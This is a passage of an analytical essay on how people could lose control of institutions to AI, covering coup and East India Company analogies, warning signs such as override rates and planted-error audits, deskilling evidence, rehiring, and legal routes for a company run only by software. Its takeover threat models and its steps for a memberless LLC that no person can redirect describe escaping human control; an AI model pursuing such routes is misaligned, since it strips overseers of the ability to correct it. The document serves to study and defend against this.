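After a coup, the new rulers would still have to govern. The strikers of 1920 defeated a coup because Berlin could not function without them. If AI ran the power stations and government offices as well as the army, a strike would achieve much less. Companies that automate for ordinary commercial reasons could therefore make a coup easier to sustain.

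A successful coup of this kind would leave a few people in control rather than AI. It would replace the government but could leave most of the state in place, since a dictator may find it useful to keep an obedient parliament and obedient courts. Even the dictator would be safe only if the AI were truly loyal, unlike the one that advises officials in *AI 2027*.

### The East India Company in Bengal

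The English East India Company, a trading firm with shareholders in London, combined both routes when it took over Bengal. In the 1750s a nawab governed Bengal, formally on behalf of the Mughal emperor in Delhi. The Company secretly agreed with one of the nawab's commanders, Mir Jafar, that he would hold back his troops, and in June 1757 its small army defeated the nawab at Plassey. The Company made Mir Jafar nawab and a few years later replaced him with his son-in-law.

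| Year | What kept its name | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1757 | The office of nawab | The Company chose who held it |
| 1765 | The emperor's sovereignty and the nawab's court | The emperor granted the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes |
| 1772 | The nawab's court, on a much smaller allowance | The Company took direct charge of tax collection and moved the treasury to Calcutta |
| 1790 | The nawab's title | The Company took over the criminal courts |
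| 1858 | The nawab's title | Britain ended Mughal rule and transferred the Company's powers to the Crown |

The Company's takeover of taxation was largely modification for the nawab's government. Between 1765 and 1772, Indian officials still collected most of the taxes, under a deputy who also served the nawab. A farmer might have noticed little difference in who came to collect. The Company also kept issuing coins in the Mughal emperor's name until 1835. But the tax revenue now went to the Company, which also controlled the army, so the nawab had no means of refusing it anything. The function of taxation itself was a case of replacement, because an outside organisation had taken it over.

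The British Parliament then gradually took power from the Company in a similar way. From 1784 a government board in London supervised the Company's rule in India, and by 1833 the Company had lost its remaining trading rights. It kept governing under its own name until its Indian soldiers rebelled in 1857. The following year Parliament abolished its rule, and the British exiled the last emperor to Burma.

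The case also complicates the argument about taxes. The Company depended on Bengal's farmers for its revenue, but this did not make it look after them. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, estimated that a famine in 1769 and 1770 had killed perhaps a third of the population. He reported that the Company nevertheless collected more tax in 1771 than in 1768, before the famine. A ruler's need for taxes protects people only if they can refuse to pay, move away or vote the ruler out.

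Carvalho considers the devastation of Indigenous societies by colonialism the closest precedent for the worst outcome of AI. Bengal shows that old offices can survive for decades after losing their power. It doesn't show how likely this is with AI, because it is a single case with a known ending, and the rival French company in India failed to build a comparable empire. It also doesn't show that delegation alone is enough for a government to lose power, because the British East India Company won its position in battle.

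The Company was also made up of people, and it depended on many others. Most of its soldiers were Indian, as were the clerks and bankers who kept its government running. When those soldiers rebelled, they failed to end British rule, but they brought down the Company because Parliament then took away its powers. An AI-run army would have no soldiers who could rebel, and there might be no parliament that could take away the AI's powers.

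## Warning signs

People who want to know whether they are losing control to AI have to choose which signs to watch, because some appear long after control has shifted. When the East India Company took over the Mughal emperor's taxes in Bengal in 1765, the tax accounts showed the change at once, but the coins carried the emperor's name until 1835.

A useful warning sign changes early enough for people to act on it, is measurable now, and does not come from the system it is used to monitor. Chin and colleagues describe the corresponding failures, in which indicators lag, sensors are missing, or information arrives distorted.

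Distortion is a particular danger when AI writes the reports. At the home insurer described earlier, the software drafts the director's quarterly statement and decides which claims people see. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a similar problem for arms inspectors. A treaty banned the SS-20 missile but not another missile that looked identical from outside, so experts developed a neutron detector to tell them apart. No comparable instrument can yet establish what an AI system will do, so the best signs come from outsiders' own records and tests.

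### Signs of replacement

The earliest sign of replacement should be a narrowing cost gap between AI-only and human production. In the sudden transition that Imas and colleagues model, AI-only production starts about 13% more expensive than human production at the lowest wage people will accept. The gap shrinks steadily until the human firms close.

But an economist who compared the actual accounts of the two kinds of firm would find no gap at any stage, because wages at the human firms would have adjusted, as horse prices did when tractors arrived. The comparison therefore has to use the lowest pay at which people would stay, which researchers can only estimate.

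One way to measure the AI side is to give an AI-only team 1,000 loan applications and add up the full cost of reaching acceptable decisions, including checks and corrections. No statistical agency publishes such a figure by industry. The result could be misleading if suppliers were selling AI below cost, or if the test left out licences and customers' trust.

The market share of firms with almost no employees would show whether their lower costs were winning customers. American statistics already count businesses without employees separately, but most of these are people working for themselves, such as drivers and hairdressers. A tax office could instead look for firms with large sales, no payroll and high spending on computing. A small share would still be a warning sign if it was growing fast, since new technologies usually spend years with only a few per cent of the market.

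Trade between AI agents could reveal whether an economy is forming that doesn't need human customers. Payment companies can identify some of this trade, but the total is weak evidence by itself because it includes sales that serve people, such as when someone's AI assistant buys groceries from a shop's AI agent. Sales between AI-only firms would be stronger evidence if the products never reached a person, even after several further sales. Statisticians already trace which industries buy from which, though they don't separate AI-only firms. This sign would probably appear fairly late, because the first AI-only firms would have to sell to people.

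Closures of human firms are also a late warning sign, and official figures add a delay. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics waits until a workplace has had no employees for a year before counting it as permanently closed. A fall in new firms that plan to hire could come sooner, much as farmers stopped breeding horses before they stopped using them. The US Census Bureau publishes monthly counts of applications for new businesses that plan to pay wages. But these applications also fall in recessions, and a founder who plans to hire nobody may still run the firm personally.

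Employment figures change even later, because falling wages can keep human firms open until AI-only firms undercut them. Notice periods and contracts then delay the layoffs. A new firm that never hires anyone doesn't appear in employment figures, so the first change visible there may be job losses at its competitors.

### How often people overrule AI

An organisation that is incrementally modified stays open, so the warning signs have to come from inside it. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people overrule AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision AI handles. He stresses trends because each act of delegation may be sensible, but thousands of them together can leave no person deciding anything.

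Programmers' reviews of AI-written code provide some real data on overrides. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who together made 11,429 such reviews over about seven months. Approvals rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of the reviewers' experience to 42.4% in the last tenth, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. In the same projects, approval of human-written code fell.

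The reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on each piece of code, so Yu and colleagues think the reviewers were probably becoming less careful. But better code would also give reviewers less to comment on. The AI tools received updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly, so they could not rule out that the reviewers were right to approve more.

A fall in overrides can mean different things depending on its cause. Suppose the insurer's software suggests payments for 10,000 claims a month, and handlers overrule it only when they spot an error. The number of overrides then falls from 800 to 200.

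| | At first | Later, if the software improved | Later, if handlers stopped checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors the software makes | 1,000 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Share of errors handlers catch | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Overrides | 800 | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong payments that go out | 200 | 50 | 800 |
| Planted errors caught, out of 50 | 40 | 40 | 10 |

The override rate is the software's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that handlers catch, so it isn't enough to work out either one. To measure the share caught, the insurer adds 50 claims with known mistakes to the handlers' ordinary work and counts how many they catch. If they catch 40, they are still checking, and the software must have improved. If they catch 10, the software is as bad as before and four times as many wrong payments are going out. Airports already test security staff this way, using software that adds images of weapons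 to X-rays of real luggage.

The test works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. If engineers train the software on past overrides, it may stop making the mistakes handlers notice and keep making the others. Handlers would then catch planted errors of the old kinds but miss the errors the software still makes. To guard against this, the insurer could ask a separate team to settle a random sample of claims without seeing the software's answers.

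*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) used a similar test on 36 people supervising a coding agent, which sometimes produced work with hidden defects. Participants who missed a defect were often very confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it.

Overruling AI less often can also be a mistake in itself. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their answer to match the AI's. These changes corrected 29 mistakes and introduced 38. An organisation can detect such changes only if it records people's own judgement before showing them the AI's.

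Even a good override rate covers only the choices people see. AI may also decide which options reach them, which Boudreaux calls agenda control. For example, the insurer's handlers cannot overrule the rejection of a claim that never reached them because it did not fit the online form.

### Other signs of modification

Less time per approval may mean that people have stopped reading, or that they have better tools. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new display of an AI agent's work. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but were no more accurate. A longer time doesn't necessarily mean more careful reading either. In Yu and colleagues' study, the median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because the code sat in a queue. An organisation would need to record the time people spend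 reading.

The share of decisions that no one reviews is easier to count, if the organisation keeps logs the AI cannot alter. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record which AI-written outputs a person reviewed, how much AI helped with the review, and any defects found later. The record of defects matters because the right amount of review varies. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

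Random audits can show when skipping review is reasonable. If a system makes errors at rate *q*, the chance that *n* audits in a row find none is (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which drops to about 5% when *n* reaches 3/*q*. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) therefore recommends about 3/*q* clean audits before anyone says that work needs no review. An insurer willing to accept errors in 1% of claims would need about 300 clean audits, and would have to repeat them whenever the software or the claims changed.

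A drill would show whether staff could still do the work unaided. Once a year, the insurer could switch off the software for a day and compare the handlers' speed and accuracy with the previous year's. Several years of results would show how quickly skills were fading. The results may overstate those skills if managers choose the date and call in their most experienced people. The drill also tests only the current staff, while the knowledge they rely on may be shrinking outside the company. MIT describes an economic model in which very accurate AI discourages people from learning for themselves, which erodes shared general knowledge.

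The source of a government's tax revenue indicates how much it still depends on people's work. More than four-fifths of American federal revenue comes from individual income taxes and payroll taxes. That share could stay high even if wages collapsed, because individual income tax also covers dividends and capital gains, including those from AI companies. Governments should therefore track taxes on work separately from taxes on ownership. Even then, revenue would change only after wages did, and a ministry can hand its decisions to software without changing where its funding comes from.

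Nobody has measured how far in advance these signs appear when AI is the cause. The lead times below are judgements based on Imas and colleagues' model, earlier technologies and the order of events at the insurer.

| Indicator | Route | Lead time | Available data | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost gap between AI-only and human production | Replacement | Long, possibly years | Scattered trials | Falling wages hide it, and suppliers may sell AI below cost |
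| Market share of firms with almost no employees | Replacement | Medium, but can shrink to months | Tax and business records | Most such firms today are self-employed people |
| Trade between AI agents | Replacement | Medium to short | Private payment records | Includes purchases made for people |
| Closures of human firms | Replacement | Short | Official statistics, with a delay | Recessions and mergers also close firms |
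| Employment | Mainly replacement | Little or none | Frequent official statistics | Can hold steady until firms close |
| Override rate | Modification | Long | Internal records and a few studies | Falls if AI improves or people stop checking |
| Time per approval | Modification | Long | Internal records | Better tools save time, and queues add it |
| Share of decisions no one reviews | Modification | Medium | Internal logs, where they exist | A person may approve without reading |
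| Staff's ability to work unaided | Modification | Medium | Almost none without drills | Managers may prepare for the test |
| Source of tax revenue | Both, for governments | Short | Public accounts | Income tax mixes wages with investment income |

Most of the signs of replacement appear outside the organisation, where a tax office or statistical agency could collect them, but the best signs of modification are in the organisation's records. It may have little reason to publish them, and outside research doesn't yet provide the missing information. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most work on the subject is either theoretical or based on artificial tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in their jobs.

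### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

There is far more data on individuals who defer to AI. *Who's in Charge?* analyses 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, between 12 and 19 December 2025. It defines people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

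The researchers could not see what people valued or did afterwards, so they rated each conversation's potential to cause one of these three distortions. One Claude model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a severe case, the assistant might confirm a user's delusion about a government plot, or the user might hand over decisions in many areas of life. In a separate check, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. Anthropic reports these approximate rates:

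| Potential distortion | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for harm, compared with less than 1% of those on software. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In about 1 conversation in 2,100, a user seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. In about 1 in 5,600, a user seemed to have acted against their values, such as by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. These are probably underestimates, since many people would not return to tell Claude what happened.

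The researchers studied the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The rise also appeared within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics cannot explain all of it. But users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings. As models improved, users may also have left fewer ratings to complain about simple mistakes, which would make other kinds of conversation a larger share of the sample.

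Users gave conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more thumbs up than average. Ratings fell below average when users had acted against their values, but stayed high when they had adopted false beliefs. User satisfaction would therefore be a poor warning sign, and an institution that relied on it might reward disempowering conversations.

The study is weak evidence about institutions. It covers one company's consumer service and looks at each conversation separately, so it cannot follow a decision through an organisation. Its definition also leaves out much of what matters in institutions, because losing a skill counts only if people need it to see the world accurately or act on their values. A claims handler who approved 400 correct payments without reading them would probably score "none", even as the insurer lost its ability to notice an incorrect payment.

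The study also still relies partly on the system it monitors, since Claude models rated conversations with Claude. The human check reduces this reliance, and the researchers published their instructions to the models so that others could repeat the work on other assistants.

### Attempts to measure human influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring influence separately in the economy, culture and the state. For the economy, they would supplement labour's share of income with the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the amount it spends without supervision. For culture, they would track how much popular content AI creates and how deep people's relationships with it become. For the state, they suggest watching AI's role in law, policy and security, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to follow. Some of these measures need clearer definitions before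 anyone can use them. For instance, if directors approve a plan that AI wrote, it is unclear whether the directors or the AI made the decision.

More than a year later, Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, wrote that no widely accepted measures existed. They proposed counting decisive coalitions, which are groups whose agreement is enough to settle a matter. Suppose a bank's credit committee has five members and decides loans by majority. Any three members can decide, so there are ten smallest possible decisive coalitions. If AI systems take two of the seats, only one of the ten consists entirely of people, but all ten include at least one person. If AI takes a third seat, people can no longer approve a loan without AI, but the three AI systems can approve one without any person.

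The method suits committees with clear voting rules. It would miss the problem in a committee of five people who always accept the software's recommendation, unless researchers also measured who really influenced the votes. RAND is developing "agency audits" from this work to assess how each new AI model might affect human decisions.

*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes an index for culture that is a weighted average of four parts: how much popular culture people create, how much of its selection and distribution they control, how much they interact with one another instead of with AI, and how diverse AI's output is. With equal weights, a fall in human creation from 80% to 40% would lower the index by only 10 points, and gains in the other parts could hide it. Sahoo partly deals with this by requiring a review if any part falls too far within a year. The measure of diversity is less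 convincing, because AI's output could become more varied while people lost influence over it. A public website, *Tracking AI Influence*, takes the simpler approach of gathering separate indicators of AI's role in society.

An index can also count good fortune as control. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) criticizes an existing measure of power for this, because it gives a high score to someone who receives rewards whatever they do. The insurer's customers could receive generous payments every year, and each payment would raise an index based on their income, even if they had no way to change how the software treats them.

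## Whether lost control could be regained

Measuring how much influence people have at one moment doesn't show whether they could regain it after losing it. Sienicki and Sienicki separate the two questions. *H*<sub>agency</sub> is people's effective influence at a given time, from 0 for none to 1 for strong influence. *Q*<sub>agency</sub> is the probability that people avoid permanently losing that influence once a hazardous process has begun, such as the steady delegation of decisions to software.

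A patient under general anaesthetic has no influence over what happens to them but will almost certainly regain it when they wake up. By contrast, when the home insurer described earlier stops hiring trainees, its staff still understand the business, but the company becomes less likely to be under human control in twenty years.

*H* and *Q* can differ widely, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose people have lost all influence, so *H* starts at zero, and each year they have a 10% chance of regaining their influence. They have a 65% chance of succeeding within ten years and will almost certainly succeed eventually, so *Q* is close to 1. Now suppose the yearly chance starts at 10% but halves every year, because the people who know how to run things are retiring. *H* still starts at zero, but *Q*, the chance of ever succeeding, is only about 0.19.

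Sienicki and Sienicki estimate neither quantity, and *H* has no agreed scale. Their distinction is most useful as a standard of evidence. Even a very long loss of control might be temporary, so anyone who predicts a permanent one has to explain why every realistic way of regaining control would remain unavailable. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss they fear "effectively irreversible", mainly because people would lose their means of resisting along with the rest of their influence. Whether that would make the loss permanent depends partly on what people would have to sacrifice to regain control.

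### Why returning can cost more than leaving

A firm may keep using AI long after it would no longer choose to adopt it. Economists call this hysteresis, which means that a change persists after its cause has gone. Avinash Dixit analysed hysteresis in 1989 for companies deciding whether to enter or leave a market, and his reasoning also applies to a firm choosing between people and AI.

Suppose human labour costs a firm 100 a year. Adopting AI costs 200 once, rebuilding the human workforce later would cost 400 once, and the interest rate is 10%. Borrowing 200 costs 20 a year in interest, so the firm adopts AI only if AI saves more than 20 a year, which means it must cost less than 80. Borrowing 400 costs 40 a year, so the firm returns to people only if AI costs more than 140. In general, with *w* for the yearly cost of people, *r* for the interest rate, *K*<sub>A</sub> for the cost of adopting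 AI and *K*<sub>H</sub> for the cost of rebuilding, the firm

adopts AI below *w* − *rK*<sub>A</sub> and returns to people above *w* + *rK*<sub>H</sub>.

If AI costs between 80 and 140 a year, the firm keeps whatever it already has. At 120, a firm that has automated pays 20 a year more than its old staff would have cost, but is still better off keeping the AI. The same can be true when the drawback is not financial. Suppose the insurer's software costs 75 a year but turns away claims the board wanted to pay, and the board values that harm at 60 a year. The total is 135, which is still below 140, so the board would keep the software despite having good reason to regret it.

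If people's skills fade and the cost of rebuilding rises to 800, the interest on that cost rises to 80 a year and the return point rises to 180.

These figures assume that the firm expects the current cost of AI to last. In Dixit's model, prices change unpredictably, so firms have a reason to wait, because a change that looks worthwhile today may look like a mistake next year. He found that this makes hysteresis significant even when the one-off costs are small. The last two rows of the table apply his equations to the example, assuming that the cost of AI has no trend but typically varies by 10% a year.

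| What the firm expects of AI's cost | Cost of rebuilding | Adopts AI below | Returns to people above |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will stay the same | 400 | 80 | 140 |
| It will stay the same | 800 | 80 | 180 |
| It will vary unpredictably | 400 | 64 | 174 |
| It will vary unpredictably | 800 | 64 | 225 |

Doubling the cost of rebuilding makes a return much less likely, but it hardly changes when the firm adopts AI, even if the firm knows about it in advance. This is because a return seems remote at the time of adoption, and the firm discounts distant costs. A well-run firm could therefore give little weight to the difficulty of going back. It also has no reason to count what its customers or the public would lose.

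### Whether skills fade

The best-known evidence that people lose skills by working with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancerous. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, published in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that in late 2021 introduced AI software for spotting growths. The clinics then used it on some days but not others.

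The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had nearly 28 years of experience on average. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without it, they found at least one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). The difference was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. On days with the software, the rate was 25.3%, no higher than before the doctors first used it.

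At the same time, in January 2022, Poland suspended its national screening programme, and the clinics used the spare capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, compared with 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been more hurried or seen a different mix of patients. The rate also fell most at the two clinics where it had been highest, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period. The doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before.

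Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less motivated and focused when working without AI. If so, their performance might recover once they could no longer expect its help.

A Norwegian trial offers a partial test. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after its removal. Less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% before and 36.3% after. Neither change was statistically significant after adjustment for differences between patients.

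Pedersen and colleagues think the Polish effect may therefore be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. But the trial could have missed a moderate loss of skill, because three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase. The experienced doctors had found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it.

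Other research is fairly reassuring. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* discusses a study in which doctors' unassisted detection rates did not decline over three years of using AI, though Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve over so long a period anyway. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better, but the study included only six doctors. A review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

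The evidence so far suggests that the loss of skill is more likely to be temporary and reversible with practice than lasting. However, the doctors in these studies still held the camera and looked at the images. At the insurer, software settles ordinary claims from start to finish, and the trainees it did not hire never learned to settle any. A colonoscopy trial cannot show how long it would take to rebuild a skill that nobody has practised for ten years.

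### Firms that hired people back

Companies have already reversed some decisions to replace staff with AI. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that an AI "voice bot" would replace 45 customer service jobs. According to Information Age, the bank admitted after weeks of pressure from workers that this had been an error. The Cootamundra Herald reports that the bank apologised on 21 August and let the employees choose between keeping their jobs, moving to another role and leaving. The reversal was easy because the bank still knew which employees to ask back and had hardly begun to operate without them.

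The Swedish payments company Klarna went further before turning back. It used a chatbot to cut its customer service costs, then began recruiting people again in 2025. Its chief executive acknowledged that the cuts had gone too far, as Bussewitz (2026) recounts in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants...*

Ford rebuilt its engineering expertise without giving up AI. Over three years it hired 350 veteran engineers, some former employees and others from its suppliers (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers*). Its AI quality tools had performed poorly, and a vice president said the company had paid too little attention to its most experienced engineers. The new hires train younger staff, reprogram the tools and run compulsory weekly design reviews. Ford still uses an AI inspection system in 33 plants. Ford rose from tenth to first among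 mainstream brands in a survey of new-car quality, though it still expects recalls to cost more than $1 billion this year. People at Ford gained more control over the AI, which may be a more realistic way to regain control than removing the AI.

Nobody knows how common such reversals are, partly because companies don't like to advertise them. In Robert Half's *The AI hiring paradox*, three in ten employers said they had cut positions after introducing AI and later restored them. Robert Half is a recruitment company, so it benefits from the message that firms still need people. HCAMag's *How can employers gain trust of workers rehired after AI layoffs?* gives Robert Half's figure for Canada, which is that 34% of employers who cut jobs while first adopting AI have since restored the same or very similar positions, so about two-thirds have not.

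The reasons were mixed too. HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course* lists two that 38% of the managers gave: AI needed more human checking than they had expected, and business had grown. Only the first is evidence that replacing people had been a mistake.

Reports differ on what returning workers cost. *'AI rebounding'* (Hong, 2026) reports that employers are asking back nearly 20% of American workers replaced by AI, and that these workers want higher pay, more job security and openness about how the company uses AI. But the research firm Forrester expects employers to quietly reverse half of AI layoffs by hiring abroad or at lower wages (Stan, 2026, *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced, and paying them less*). In the earlier example, if returning staff cost 115 a year instead of 100, the return point would rise from 140 to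 155. Hiring cheaper staff abroad would lower it, but the people who lost their jobs would not get them back.

These firms turned back because AI had disappointed them, and they were able to because they could still hire people with the right skills. Ford could recruit from its suppliers because they had kept experienced engineers. If every company in an industry automated at once, none could hire from the others. Better AI would also remove the usual reason for turning back. An insurer whose software was profitable would have no commercial motive to rebuild its claims department, even if its directors could no longer change how the software treated customers.

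### When a government took over airport screening

A state can rebuild human capacity on a larger scale than a company can. Until 2001, American airlines paid private contractors to check passengers and their bags. Pay was low, and Congress's auditors found that turnover averaged 126% a year at 19 large airports. After the attacks of 11 September, Congress created the Transportation Security Administration and gave it a year to put federal screeners in more than 400 airports. The agency hired more than 50,000 people and met the deadline in November 2002.

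The federal government had regulated screening but had never done it, so this was not strictly a case of regaining control. That makes the case more impressive in one respect, because the agency started without a workforce of its own. The case also shows that haste can be expensive, since the cost of the main recruitment contract rose from about $104 million to more than $700 million.

Circumstances were unusually favourable for the federal takeover of airport screening. New screeners needed only 40 hours of classroom training and 60 hours of on-the-job training, and the contractors kept the checkpoints running until federal staff were ready. Airlines were glad to give up the responsibility, and the contractors had too little public support to resist. Everyone could see why the government was acting, and the Senate passed its version of the law 100 to 0. A government that wanted to take lending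 back from AI-only firms would face richer owners and satisfied customers, and it would need staff who take years to train.

Regaining a function also doesn't guarantee performing it well. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had smuggled banned items past federal screeners in 67 of 70 tests.

The takeover depended on a government that could pass a law, raise money and recruit. Australia's Robodebt scheme ended because courts outside the department could overrule it. If AI came to run the courts, the budget and the police as well, no other part of the state could step in. Voters might still elect a government that promised to reverse the change, but that government would have to rely on the same AI systems to do so.

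### Which route is easier to reverse

While replacement is under way, a human alternative still operates. A bank losing borrowers to an automated lender has fewer loans each year, but it still has loan officers, records and a licence, so it could easily expand again if the new lender failed or the public turned against it. Rebuilding becomes much harder once the bank closes and its staff scatter. In a bank that is modified incrementally, there is no such sudden change, because rebuilding becomes slightly harder with every officer who leaves and every trainee the bank does not hire.

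A working alternative is not always enough to regain control, however. London still had its traders in 1998, but trading in German bond futures stayed in Frankfurt because everyone else was trading there. A market of AI-only firms that traded mainly with one another could become hard to leave for the same reason.

Replacement also creates people who would lose money if it were reversed. The automated lender has shareholders, and its customers have become used to cheap loans. To reverse the change, a government would have to ban the lender, tax it heavily or buy it, and in many countries the courts would require compensation if the state seized it. The owners could lobby against any of these measures. If AI instead replaced human institutions by seizing power, the new system would defend itself, and people would have no court to appeal to.

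Modification avoids most of these fights. The bank's board already owns the bank and can cancel the software contract without anyone's permission. The supplier would lose a customer, but it has no claim to the bank's licence or loans. But Sienicki and Sienicki note that formal authority can persist after effective influence has disappeared, as it did for the insurer's claims director.

Early on, replacement should be easier to reverse than modification, as long as human organisations still do a substantial share of the work and customers can easily move back. The new owners also have less to defend at that stage. Once the human organisations have closed, modification is easier to reverse if people can learn the work quickly or if skilled people are still available elsewhere. The board then only has to decide to reverse it and pay for doing so, as Ford did. A government trying to undo replacement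 at that point would have to overcome the owners' resistance as well as find the staff.

Legal authority is much less useful for regaining control when the work takes many years to learn and every organisation has automated it. Only people who still do the work somewhere can then restore human control. Replacement might leave more of these people than modification would. In Imas and colleagues' model, human firms can survive in small markets that a giant AI-only firm does not serve, whereas modification could spread through every firm in an industry and leave none with experienced staff. But this advantage would disappear if all the human firms closed together, as they do in the model's sudden transition. Rules that preserve human capacity would matter most for this kind of work.

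The owners' resistance matters less when the state is stronger. The screening contractors could not hold out against a united Congress, but a company that supplied a country's credit, electricity and weapons might be able to. A board trying to undo modification depends less on the state's help, but its company still has to survive competition from firms that keep their AI.

Loss of control would be hardest to reverse if it happened by both routes. An insurer might replace its claims handlers with AI, then some years later lose its customers to an AI-only rival. When the insurer closed, it would leave behind no staff who could settle claims and no board with the right to decide how to settle them.

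## Where each route can be interrupted

Before an automated lender can compete with existing banks, it needs a legal form, a bank account, someone to answer for its mistakes, and computers to run on. People still control the supply of all four, so a government can refuse them or set conditions. An existing bank that automates its own lending already has a licence and an account, so people have to interrupt that process by controlling what the bank buys, who must approve a loan, and how long the bank can delegate each task to AI.

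### How software could run a company

Software cannot own property or sign contracts, but a company can. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, Bayern (2019) argues that American law already allows a company that no person runs. The method uses a limited liability company (LLC), a common form for small businesses that lets founders write the internal rules almost freely.

1. A founder sets up an LLC and becomes its only member, or owner.
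2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The founder transfers the software and any equipment to the company.
4. The founder resigns, and the company has no members left.

The company could then own a building, lend money or sue a borrower. The software would not have to be intelligent, but it would need some way to hire a lawyer, because a company that doesn't respond to a lawsuit loses by default.

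Matthew Scherer, Bayern's main critic on this point, thinks courts would not let the company continue after the founder resigned. New York's statute, for example, defines an LLC as an organisation of one or more persons. Bayern replies that the same statute lets an LLC continue for a time without members, so the definition cannot settle the matter. Bayern also suggests two ways to give a company members who have no practical power over it. The founder could set up two LLCs, make each the other's only member besides the founder, and then resign from both. Or the founder could pay 1,000 strangers a small sum to become members and require 990 of them to agree before anyone could change the software's instructions.

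A founder would need only one state to accept such an arrangement, because American courts judge a company's internal affairs by the law of the state where it was formed. States earn money by attracting companies, and Lynn LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) argues that competition among states creates a risk to the whole system and makes it harder for politicians to correct the results.

The state could still dissolve such a company, and regulators could still fine it. But nobody inside would have the power to give it a new goal, which is the first thing Chin and colleagues require for control. Bayern (2019) wrote on an Oxford law blog that only a fundamental overhaul of business law could prevent such companies. A narrower rule might achieve much of the same result by requiring every company to name a person who could change its software's instructions without anyone else's consent.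 The rule would have to be federal, or founders would go to a state that lacked it.

Enforcing the rule would be hard because operating agreements are private and a founder could name a member who does not exist. A law passed in 2021 required most small American companies to tell the Treasury who controls them, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

### State laws on AI personhood

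Several states have tried to settle the question by declaring that AI cannot be a legal person. Idaho, Utah and North Dakota have barred government bodies from recognising it as one, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts related bills in twelve states since 2022 and lists Tennessee's among four that have passed, but The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) still described the Tennessee bill as pending in June. The table gives the latest reported stage of the main laws and bills.

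| State | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|
| Idaho, North Dakota, Utah | Laws passed in 2022, 2023 and 2024 |
| Tennessee | Passed by one count, pending in June 2026 by another |
| Oklahoma | The House passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026 |
| Ohio | A bill went to a House committee in September 2025 |
| Missouri, South Carolina, Washington | Legislators introduced bills |
| Kentucky | A legislator announced a bill in September 2026 |

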